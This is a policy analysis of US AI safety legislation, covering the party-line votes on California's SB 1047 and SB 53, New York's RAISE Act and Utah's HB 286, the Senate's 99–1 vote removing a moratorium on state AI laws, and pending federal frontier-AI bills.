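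The left still cites warnings from industry insiders when they suit its argument. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), a congresswoman blames the leading AI companies but believes their engineers and scientists, and asks how many more of them must warn of catastrophe before Congress regulates the industry.

### Government, China and Anthropic's money

Toscano's accusation shows why the size of government is a problem for the alliance. The Declaration demands independent oversight with the power to ban systems but does not name an agency to provide it. A union may want a strong federal regulator, while a conservative who thinks Washington colludes with Silicon Valley may prefer lawsuits, parental control or state law. This may be why defending state AI laws suited both sides so well in 2025.

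Child safety is the least controversial motive for left and right to join forces, but opponents of a safety measure can form cross-partisan coalitions too. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to have a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups object that age checks would make people identify themselves to use the internet. One of these groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against age-check mandates with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that favours small government.

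Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* warns that "coalitions of convenience" may break up once debate moves from disclosure to enforcement. Penta, a consultancy, advises companies to get involved while party lines are still unclear, so it has an interest in describing them as unclear. But the age-check dispute supports its warning.

China divides the alliance less visibly because the Declaration avoids the subject, mentioning national security but neither China nor a treaty. Team Human's pledge, however, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that neither the United States nor China wins by building something it cannot control, and points to Xi Jinping's willingness to discuss keeping AI out of nuclear command. Nationalists may accept that reasoning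 but still object to inspectors or an international body, which would limit American sovereignty as well as China's.

The most open quarrel is within the AI Safety faction, over Anthropic's money. The company gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports rules for frontier AI and is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. Some safety campaigners consider Anthropic the best hope among the companies, while others consider it hypocritical. Gage's November guide uses Public First to represent the AI Safety faction, although several of the best-known safety groups publicly reject Anthropic, its main donor.

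On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public while racing to build the technology it warns about, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Tegmark and Aguirre signed, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Joe Allen, a right-wing critic of transhumanism.

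Distrust of one company's executives also attracted Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who champions faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, and Tim Estes, chairman of Alliance for a Better Future. Gage describes that organisation as a pro-AI group that backs Republicans and lists it as an ally of the industry's main super PAC network. This distrust thus attracted both people who want strict limits on frontier AI and people who want hardly any, and they would probably take opposite sides on almost any safety bill.

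## How have state legislators voted on AI safety bills?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in 2025. All three bills dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Democrats controlled all four chambers and cast most of the yes votes. California's Republicans mostly opposed SB 1047 by the time it neared final passage, but some of them later supported SB 53, which required much less of AI companies. The Democratic governors of both states did more to stop or weaken these bills than Republican legislators did.

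### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. No public model was that large yet, according to Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. The bill also required companies that spent $10 million modifying a model to test it, CalMatters (2024) reported.

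According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill's final text required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for later violations, or about $10 million and then $30 million for a model just above the threshold.

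Wiener softened the bill as it advanced. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April would have created a state division to oversee frontier models and required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In mid-August he removed the oversight division and the perjury clause. He had already narrowed the shutdown duty after developers of open-source models objected.

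### Both sides claimed to oppose big tech

SB 1047's sponsors used both elite frames. The Center for AI Safety presented elites as messengers, quoting its own 2023 statement on extinction to a Senate committee and pointing out that industry leaders had signed it. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, presented them as culprits, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, to the disadvantage of start-ups. An early version of the bill therefore required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and forbade them to discriminate between customers. The summary of the final text does not include these rules, so the clauses aimed most directly at a tech elite seem to have been removed before the last votes.

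Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists, combined the two frames by warning of the danger as an insider and blaming the companies for it. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), he said the companies were "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization" and could not be allowed to grade their own homework.

Opponents said SB 1047 would benefit the largest AI companies. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players" by favouring existing models over new ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it, presenting itself as a defender of "Little Tech". Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the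 European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Meta also had its own reason to worry, because anyone can download its open models and it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

The accusation of regulatory capture doesn't fit well with the opposition of OpenAI and Meta, which were among the established companies the bill would supposedly have favoured. Wiener said that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties, which follows from the $100 million threshold. Opponents had a better argument about indirect effects, since a start-up that builds on a free model is worse off if the developer stops releasing it. Some people who liked the bill's aims also worried about capture. One group warned the committee that a public computing cluster planned in the bill might come to depend on donations from the companies the bill regulated.

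The bill's supporters and opponents did not divide neatly by party or class. Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported it, as did the progressive network Indivisible, a council of California ironworkers' unions, and Mark Ruffalo, Jane Fonda and more than 100 other Hollywood figures. The AI scientists Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and trade associations for manufacturers and advertisers. Nine Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren.

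Lofgren objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical extreme risks and neglected problems such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Democrats could use her argument to oppose a safety bill without defending AI companies. Legislators in Sacramento could therefore vote no and still side with leading members of their party.

### How the parties voted in California

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) records each member's vote on SB 1047 but not each member's party, so the party split here comes from matching names to parties. Among members who voted, 46 of 53 Democrats (87 percent) and 2 of 11 Republicans (18 percent) voted yes, a difference of 69 points. Six more Republicans and nine more Democrats did not vote, two of them because of illness. California bills need a majority of the whole chamber, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.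 If nonvoters are counted as no votes, support was 74 percent among Democrats and 12 percent among Republicans, a difference of 62 points.

Five other votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 can be split by party. The legislators' names or party totals come from the California Legislature (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) and two services that compile legislative records, LegiScan (*Roll Call*, 2024) and Open States (*Vote on SB 1047*, 2024; *Vote on SB 53*, 2025).

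| Vote | Date | Democrats (yes, no, not voting) | Republicans (yes, no, not voting) | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate Governmental Organization Committee | April 23, 2024 | 9, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 3 | 0 points |
| SB 1047, Assembly Privacy Committee | June 18, 2024 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | No Republican voted |
| SB 1047, full Assembly | August 28, 2024 | 46, 7, 9 | 2, 9, 6 | 69 points |
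| SB 53, full Senate (early version) | May 28, 2025 | 27, 0, 3 | 10, 0, 0 | 0 points |
| SB 53, Assembly Judiciary Committee | July 1, 2025 | 9, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0 points |
| SB 53, Assembly Privacy Committee | September 11, 2025 | 11, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 50 points |

Early press counts are often slightly wrong. CalMatters reported the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 48 to 15, but the journal records it as 48 to 16. The provisional Assembly count on SB 53 was 45 to 7, while FastDemocracy (2025), a bill-tracking service, lists 59 yes votes. Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call as long as the outcome doesn't change, which explains how the yes count can grow by 14.

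The two Republicans who supported SB 1047 were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Mathis told the Assembly, "You have to put guardrails", and said the companies had to be responsible players. He did not attack billionaires or cite executives' warnings.

Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 does not seem to have helped with other Republicans in the Assembly, where 9 of the 11 who voted opposed the bill. He had endorsed Trump for president in July, so this was a good opportunity for a wealthy messenger popular on the right to sway Republican legislators. But he announced his support on August 26, only two days before the vote, which left very little time for it to have an effect, and he called the decision a tough one.

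Republican opposition to SB 1047 hardened over the summer. The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 to 1, with seven members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). In June, all three Republicans on the Assembly's privacy committee, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, declined to vote, but in August they all voted no. The Senate passed the amended bill on August 29 by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy (2024). Only eight senators had not voted yes in May, so at least one of the nine opponents had previously supported the bill.

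Opposition grew during these months even though the bill was getting weaker. A likely reason is that members often let a bill through its early stages and look harder at it when it may become law. Companies and their investors also campaigned harder in the summer, and their efforts reached Democrats too. Jacqui Irwin voted yes in the privacy committee in June and no on the floor in August. Evan Low, another of the seven Democrats who voted no, represented part of Silicon Valley.

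### Rival polls and the governor's veto

Both sides commissioned polls to persuade the governor and legislators that the public was on their side. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times in July and August 2024. It told respondents that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support ranged from 59 to 70 percent.

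In its poll, the California Chamber of Commerce told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how AI could be developed, and that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats. It also told them that some people thought such rules would drive jobs and investment out of California. Twenty-eight percent of respondents supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

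The chamber's question was the more misleading. It did not mention safety or catastrophe, and it portrayed a bureaucrat bullying small firms, though a start-up would have had to comply only if it spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. The institute's question was also lopsided, because it portrayed a careless AI company and gave no argument against the bill. The gap of at least 31 points in support suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion of SB 1047 and were reacting to whichever description they heard. Legislators could easily dismiss either result.

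Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He argued that the rules needed to adapt as the technology changed, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His message did not describe the danger as hype or the bill as the project of an elite.

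Democrats held enough seats to override the veto without Republican votes. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, six short of the threshold. Democrats held 62 Assembly seats, and 46 Democrats had voted for the bill there. The legislature did not attempt an override. The outcome therefore depended more on the Democratic governor and the 16 Democratic assembly members who voted no or did not vote than on Republicans.

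### SB 53 and the members who changed their votes

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group and appointed Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as one of its leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to follow its advice. Li's role therefore lent authority to the ideas behind SB 53. Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill would "codify" the safety practices that several Californian companies had adopted voluntarily, so that they would compete under the same rules.

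A California Legislature analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, and its approach "very light-touch". Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not forbid releasing a dangerous model, and its fines are at most $1 million per violation, about a tenth of what a first offence under SB 1047 could have cost the developer of a $100 million model.

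The Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favour. In July the bill was still titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", according to FastDemocracy (2025), so it concerned a public computing cluster and protection for employees. The vote is therefore not evidence that Republican senators supported safety rules for frontier companies.

Wiener and the Assembly's privacy committee added the main safety rules later that summer. The Senate passed the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, with three members absent, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In May, three Democrats had not voted and every other senator had voted yes, so at least five of the eight opponents must have supported the earlier version. If no Democrat voted against the bill in September, all eight were Republicans who had switched from yes to no. In the Assembly, the Republican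 Alexandra Macedo voted yes in committee in July, before the bill became stricter, and no in September.

Two other Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, moved in the opposite direction, voting against SB 1047 on the Assembly floor in 2024 and for SB 53 in 2025. Dixon also voted for SB 53 in two committees, including on September 11, when the safety rules were already in the text. Among Democrats, Irwin returned to voting yes, and Cottie Petrie-Norris, who had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53 in committee. These are only four people, but comparing the same legislators' votes on two bills avoids many of the differences between legislatures.

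The campaign for the bill had not changed much. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Wiener also described the two bills similarly, having already told colleagues in 2024 that SB 1047's duties followed the best practices of leading developers. The milder text therefore explains the new supporters better than a change in framing does.

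In August 2024, Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53 a few days before the final votes. Legislators have a harder time arguing that rules are unworkable when a company the bill would regulate endorses them. But Anthropic was more willing to endorse SB 53 because the bill mostly asked for things it already did, so the votes don't show how much its support mattered apart from the bill being weaker.

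In 2025 the privacy committee amended SB 53 to require annual third-party audits from 2030. The California Assembly said the delay would give the small auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the requirement to get the bill passed. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors instead. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks, using criteria it must develop by the start of 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess.

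The next day Newsom signed a package of laws to protect children from AI chatbots, with fines of up to $1 million per child. These penalties are potentially much larger than those in the modest law on mass casualties, which California's leaders had taken two years to agree on. Companies cannot argue that the danger to children is hypothetical.

### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill than the version that will take effect. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, and both chambers approved it by large majorities in June 2025. The technology industry lobbied against it for the rest of the year. Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed replacing most of the bill with a version of SB 53. After negotiating with the sponsors, she signed the original on December 19, near her legal deadline, on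 condition that the legislature amend it in 2026.

| Bill | Large developers covered | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Yes | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent |
| SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million per violation |
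| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, with the agreed amendments | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors still got some of what they wanted. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them and charge them for its costs. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Trump's opposition did not deter Hochul, who signed the law eight days after he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

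The size of the majorities is poor evidence of an unusual coalition, because New York's senators agree on most of what reaches the floor. In the same session they passed a bill on labelling AI-generated content by 58 to 1 and one on government agencies' use of automated decisions by 59 to 0 (New York State Senate, 2025). They also passed a bill on the security of mobile payments by 58 to 1. Legislators may also vote more readily for a strict bill if they expect the governor to negotiate changes to it.

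The New York and California laws suggest that both governors would accept rules requiring companies to publish what they do, but not a ban on risky releases. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it ignored smaller models, cannot fully explain why he rejected that bill and accepted SB 53. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so it covers no more small models than SB 1047 would have. Its yearly reviews of definitions partly meet his demand for adaptable rules, but the lighter duties and the companies' milder opposition were probably more important.

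### A Republican bill in Utah

Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers in Utah, so an AI safety bill there shows how the party handles disagreement among its own members. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who once worked for Google, sponsored HB 286. It would have required frontier AI companies to publish plans for protecting the public from severe risks and for protecting children, and given whistleblowers legal protection. The bill combined catastrophic risk with harm to children, the danger Republicans most wanted to prevent.

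A Utah House committee approved the bill. In February, White House officials told legislators that they opposed it and thought amendments could not fix it, and it had not become law when the session ended in March. This sequence suggests that White House opposition mattered, but bills fail for many reasons in a 45-day session, and the committee vote does not show how the full House would have voted.

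Utah's Republicans had little general objection to regulating AI. In 2025 they had passed a law on chatbots that offer mental health support, which restricts the sale of users' personal information. HB 286, the frontier bill, was different because it covered the companies that the president wanted to protect from state rules, and because opposing it carried few risks at home. Toscano and Stone's survey suggests that siding against state AI laws can cost Republicans votes in the most pro-Trump states, but few Utah voters probably knew what HB 286 was. Legislators could therefore expect to let the bill die without most constituents noticing, while the White House would notice if they defied it.

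Child safety gave Fiefia's colleagues a conservative reason to support the bill, and distrust of large technology companies gave them a populist one, but the bill did not become law. In California, most Republicans who voted on SB 1047 opposed it even though no Republican was president at the time. Trump therefore cannot have caused their opposition by giving orders as president, but objections from business groups could have.

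### What the votes can say about framing

Business opposition to SB 1047 extended well beyond AI developers to manufacturers, advertisers and the state chamber of commerce. The bill's opponents had worked to make other companies feel threatened by describing the rules as a burden on start-ups and on every business that adapts a model. California's Republicans mostly voted with the businesses opposing the bill, though six avoided the vote. Colorado's Republicans had also mostly sided with business on an insurance bill in 2021.

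One-party control makes California a weak test of whether class language can win over Republicans. Wiener could pass SB 1047 and SB 53 with Democratic votes alone, so he had no pressing reason to adopt arguments that Republicans would like. LegiScan labels both bills as partisan because every sponsor was a Democrat, regardless of how legislators voted. A sponsor in a closely divided legislature would have to bargain with the other party, and might choose a different frame, a weaker bill or both.

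The charge that safety laws serve a tech elite did not stop SB 1047 in the legislature, but it was useful to Democrats who wanted to oppose the bill. They could say they were protecting small companies and open research, while large companies lobbied for the same result. That argument was harder to make against SB 53, because a rule that applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million hardly threatens start-ups. The biggest companies also could not easily object to publishing what they said they were already doing.

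## Why did the US Senate vote 99–1 to keep state AI laws?

Early on July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The count may overstate cross-partisan opposition to the moratorium, because its sponsor said that hours earlier the Senate had been about to pass a five-year version.

### A moratorium in a budget bill

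The House's original ban, a section of about 450 words (Tuquero, 2025), would have stopped state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes narrow exceptions for measures that favoured innovation and for laws not specific to AI. The ban would have reached rules on hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. That vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because they were also voting on taxes and immigration.

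A budget bill suited the moratorium's supporters because Congress can pass one through reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster and needs only a simple Senate majority. But the Byrd Rule restricts provisions in such bills that mainly concern something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants. He also renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the new version.

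Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a condition on $500 million of new grants. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the text threatened the whole $42 billion programme.

Microsoft and Meta treated the moratorium as a top priority, and White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Sam Altman had told Cruz in May that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but here he was arguing as an executive for fewer rules.

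### The deal between Blackburn and Cruz

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the ban would weaken state laws on children's safety and privacy. Over the last weekend in June, she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years. Their amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), also exempted generally applicable laws, such as those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

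Blackburn had won exemptions for children and performers, but there was none for catastrophic risk. The pause would almost certainly have covered laws requiring frontier companies to publish safety plans, because such laws apply only to AI and impose paperwork. A state could have kept these laws by refusing its share of the $500 million. A state that took the money and enforced them anyway could have lost grants, and the amendment did not clearly limit that loss to the new money.

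Opponents thought the exemptions were worthless. More than 130 organisations argued that laws written for AI burden it by design, so companies could challenge almost any of them in court. Blackburn withdrew from the deal after one day. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* quotes her as saying that states must stay free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She therefore objected to preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them.

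### What the 99 votes measured

On the Senate floor, Cruz said the deal "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific the night before. He blamed its collapse on outside interests, including Communist China, Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI". He then withdrew the amendment. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested deciding Blackburn's motion to strike the original moratorium by voice vote, which records no names. Blackburn insisted on a roll call.

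All 47 Democrats and allied independents voted yes, as did 52 of the 53 Republicans. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote. He did not speak in the short debate on the motion, and later that day he also voted against the whole bill.

After the compromise fell through, only a ten-year ban remained, and Cruz voted to strike his own measure. A Republican who voted to keep it would have offended governors in their own party without gaining anything. The Senate was also near the end of a 27-hour voting session, and Republicans wanted to finish the bill before July 4.

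The deal would probably have split the parties sharply. If every Democrat had opposed it, Cruz would have needed at least 50 Republicans and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. If he was right that he had the votes, at least 94 percent of Republicans and no Democrats would have voted for the pause, on the same night that the same senators voted 99–1 to keep state AI laws.

Cruz had a reason to exaggerate his support, and Axios (2025) reported that the moratorium had struggled to attract enough votes. But *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) also describes momentum behind the amended version until Blackburn withdrew her support. Cruz could lose no more than three Republicans. Blackburn was one, and Susan Collins, who backed the motion to strike, was probably another. The outcome may have depended on one or two senators, with most of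 the other Republicans following once the result was certain.

### What the opponents argued

On June 27, 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had made the same request in May. More than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, according to MeriTalk, and Pluribus News covered an event where Republican legislators argued against it. Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee published opponents' statements in two collections, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* and *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

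| Opponents | Argument | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Republican governors | It would undo states' work to protect people from misuse of AI | Republican governors |
| Attorneys general of both parties | It would destroy reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Republican state legislators | Congress can learn from the states, and ten years is too long | Pluribus News |
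| Common Sense Media, a child-safety group | It would reverse progress in protecting children from social media and AI | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Blackburn, speaking for entertainers | States protect performers' likenesses, and Congress has failed to | Congressional Record |
| Longshore workers' union | States could not protect workers from AI and automation | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety | States need their rules on self-driving cars | Senate Commerce Committee |
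| AI safety advocates | It was a gift to an industry avoiding accountability | PBS |

Conservative organisations also opposed the moratorium. Cantwell's account of the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists both the Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. The Institute for Family Studies, closer to the populist right, opposed preemption too. Its researchers Toscano and Stone later pointed out that Sacks, whom Trump asked to help draft a national AI policy, was a "billionaire AI investor".

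Hardly any of the public case concerned catastrophic risk. Cantwell's staff chose 13 statements for a collection on the Blackburn–Cruz deal. Five mentioned children or young people, four attacked Big Tech or technology companies, and none mentioned extinction, terrorism or loss of control. The collection probably overstates the importance of children, because the exemption for child safety was then the main subject of dispute. But neither Blackburn nor Cruz mentioned catastrophe on the floor either, and Cantwell's own examples were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law, so governors had none to defend.

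Democrats and campaigners were the ones who most often framed elites as the culprits. Cantwell called the deal "just another giveaway to tech companies", and the Tech Oversight Project called it "AI amnesty". Elected Republicans mostly made other arguments. Republican governors opened their letter by praising Trump's bill, then asked Congress to remove one small part of it. Republican senators objected, according to Axios, that their states already had valuable AI rules and that the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk. Members of the coalition could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on whom to blame, because it threatened something each of them already had.

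### Trump takes a side

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They considered using the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly asked Congress to act. In June he had praised the deal to Cruz in private, so Republican governors could oppose the moratorium and still call themselves his supporters. His public request made that harder.

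Most of the attorneys general still opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a new letter on November 26, with four fewer signatories than in May. The letter again stressed scams, deepfakes and harm to children and older people. The same day, a group of House members wrote to congressional leaders opposing a moratorium in the defence bill, and the attempt to include one failed.

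It is hard to tell from that failure how many Republicans still opposed preemption. A defence bill can face a filibuster, so 47 Democrats were enough to block preemption, and Republicans who disliked it could stay quiet. On the July budget bill, by contrast, a handful of Republicans could decide the outcome. The Senate has not held a comparable roll call since.

On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, reviving the kind of pressure that Cruz had failed to get through the Senate. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president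 has no authority to eliminate state laws.

Federal pressure continued in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado had already retreated in May. After Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI, the state replaced it before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but businesses had been fighting the law since before Trump's order.

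The order deterred few legislators elsewhere. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Utah was an exception on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia had told the 2025 event that a decade was "a lifetime in technology", and in 2026 his safety bill failed after the White House opposed it.

### Preemption in the polls

The Institute for Family Studies surveyed 1,000 voters in June 2025 and another 1,000 in November. Both times, opponents of preempting state AI laws outnumbered supporters by about three to one. In its larger survey, published in January 2026, 62 percent wanted states to be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home. The institute campaigns against preemption, though several respondents to the larger survey complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI.

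In Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment, Democrats reacted strongly against candidates who backed limits on state regulation. Republicans nationally were close to neutral, but those in Louisiana and Michigan were much more hostile. The survey appeared after Trump's order, so he had not persuaded Republicans in his strongest states, where backing such limits reduced support for candidates. He may have softened opinion elsewhere, but the institute had not run the same experiment before he took a side.

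Asking about AI "in businesses and at home" also leaves out the most important choice for frontier AI, which is whether states or Congress should set the rules for companies that train the most powerful models. A voter may want her state to regulate chatbots and hiring software but prefer that Congress regulate those companies.

### Narrower preemption

Later proposals in Congress offered something in return for overriding the states. Blackburn, the Republican who had led the fight against the moratorium, released her own national framework, a large federal bill whose title abbreviates to the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and which promises to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". This was consistent with her position in 2025, when she had said that federal protections should come first.

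In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, frontier companies would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The left side of the 2025 alliance still opposed a freeze, even in a bill that had a Democratic co-author and imposed duties on the companies.

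Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is much narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that protect minors, laws that apply generally, rules for businesses that use AI, or states' own purchasing.

The bill would spare most of what governors, parents' groups and attorneys general had defended, but it would override rules like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which few of them had mentioned. Advocates of frontier safety laws benefited in 2025 because the proposed ban was so broad that it threatened all of these groups. They would have fewer allies against a narrow ban, though they would no longer need the state laws if the federal rules were strong enough.

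Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. On November 19, 2026, she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her chances there. Her plan would need a way to decide which of two laws protects people more, which could be difficult when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports and the federal law requires stricter audits.

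## Why has Congress not passed a frontier AI safety law?

By early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had held a floor vote on a frontier AI safety bill, although members of both parties had written several. Senators could not agree on how much to demand of AI companies. House Republican leaders thought the companies should handle safety themselves. When AI executives asked for a law that autumn, two prominent Republicans accused the industry of shaping the rules for its own benefit.

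### Four bipartisan efforts

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main proposals as they stood in mid-September.

| Effort | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Introduced; no floor vote |
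| "Kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a shutdown mechanism in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers | Introduced July 23, 2026; no floor vote |
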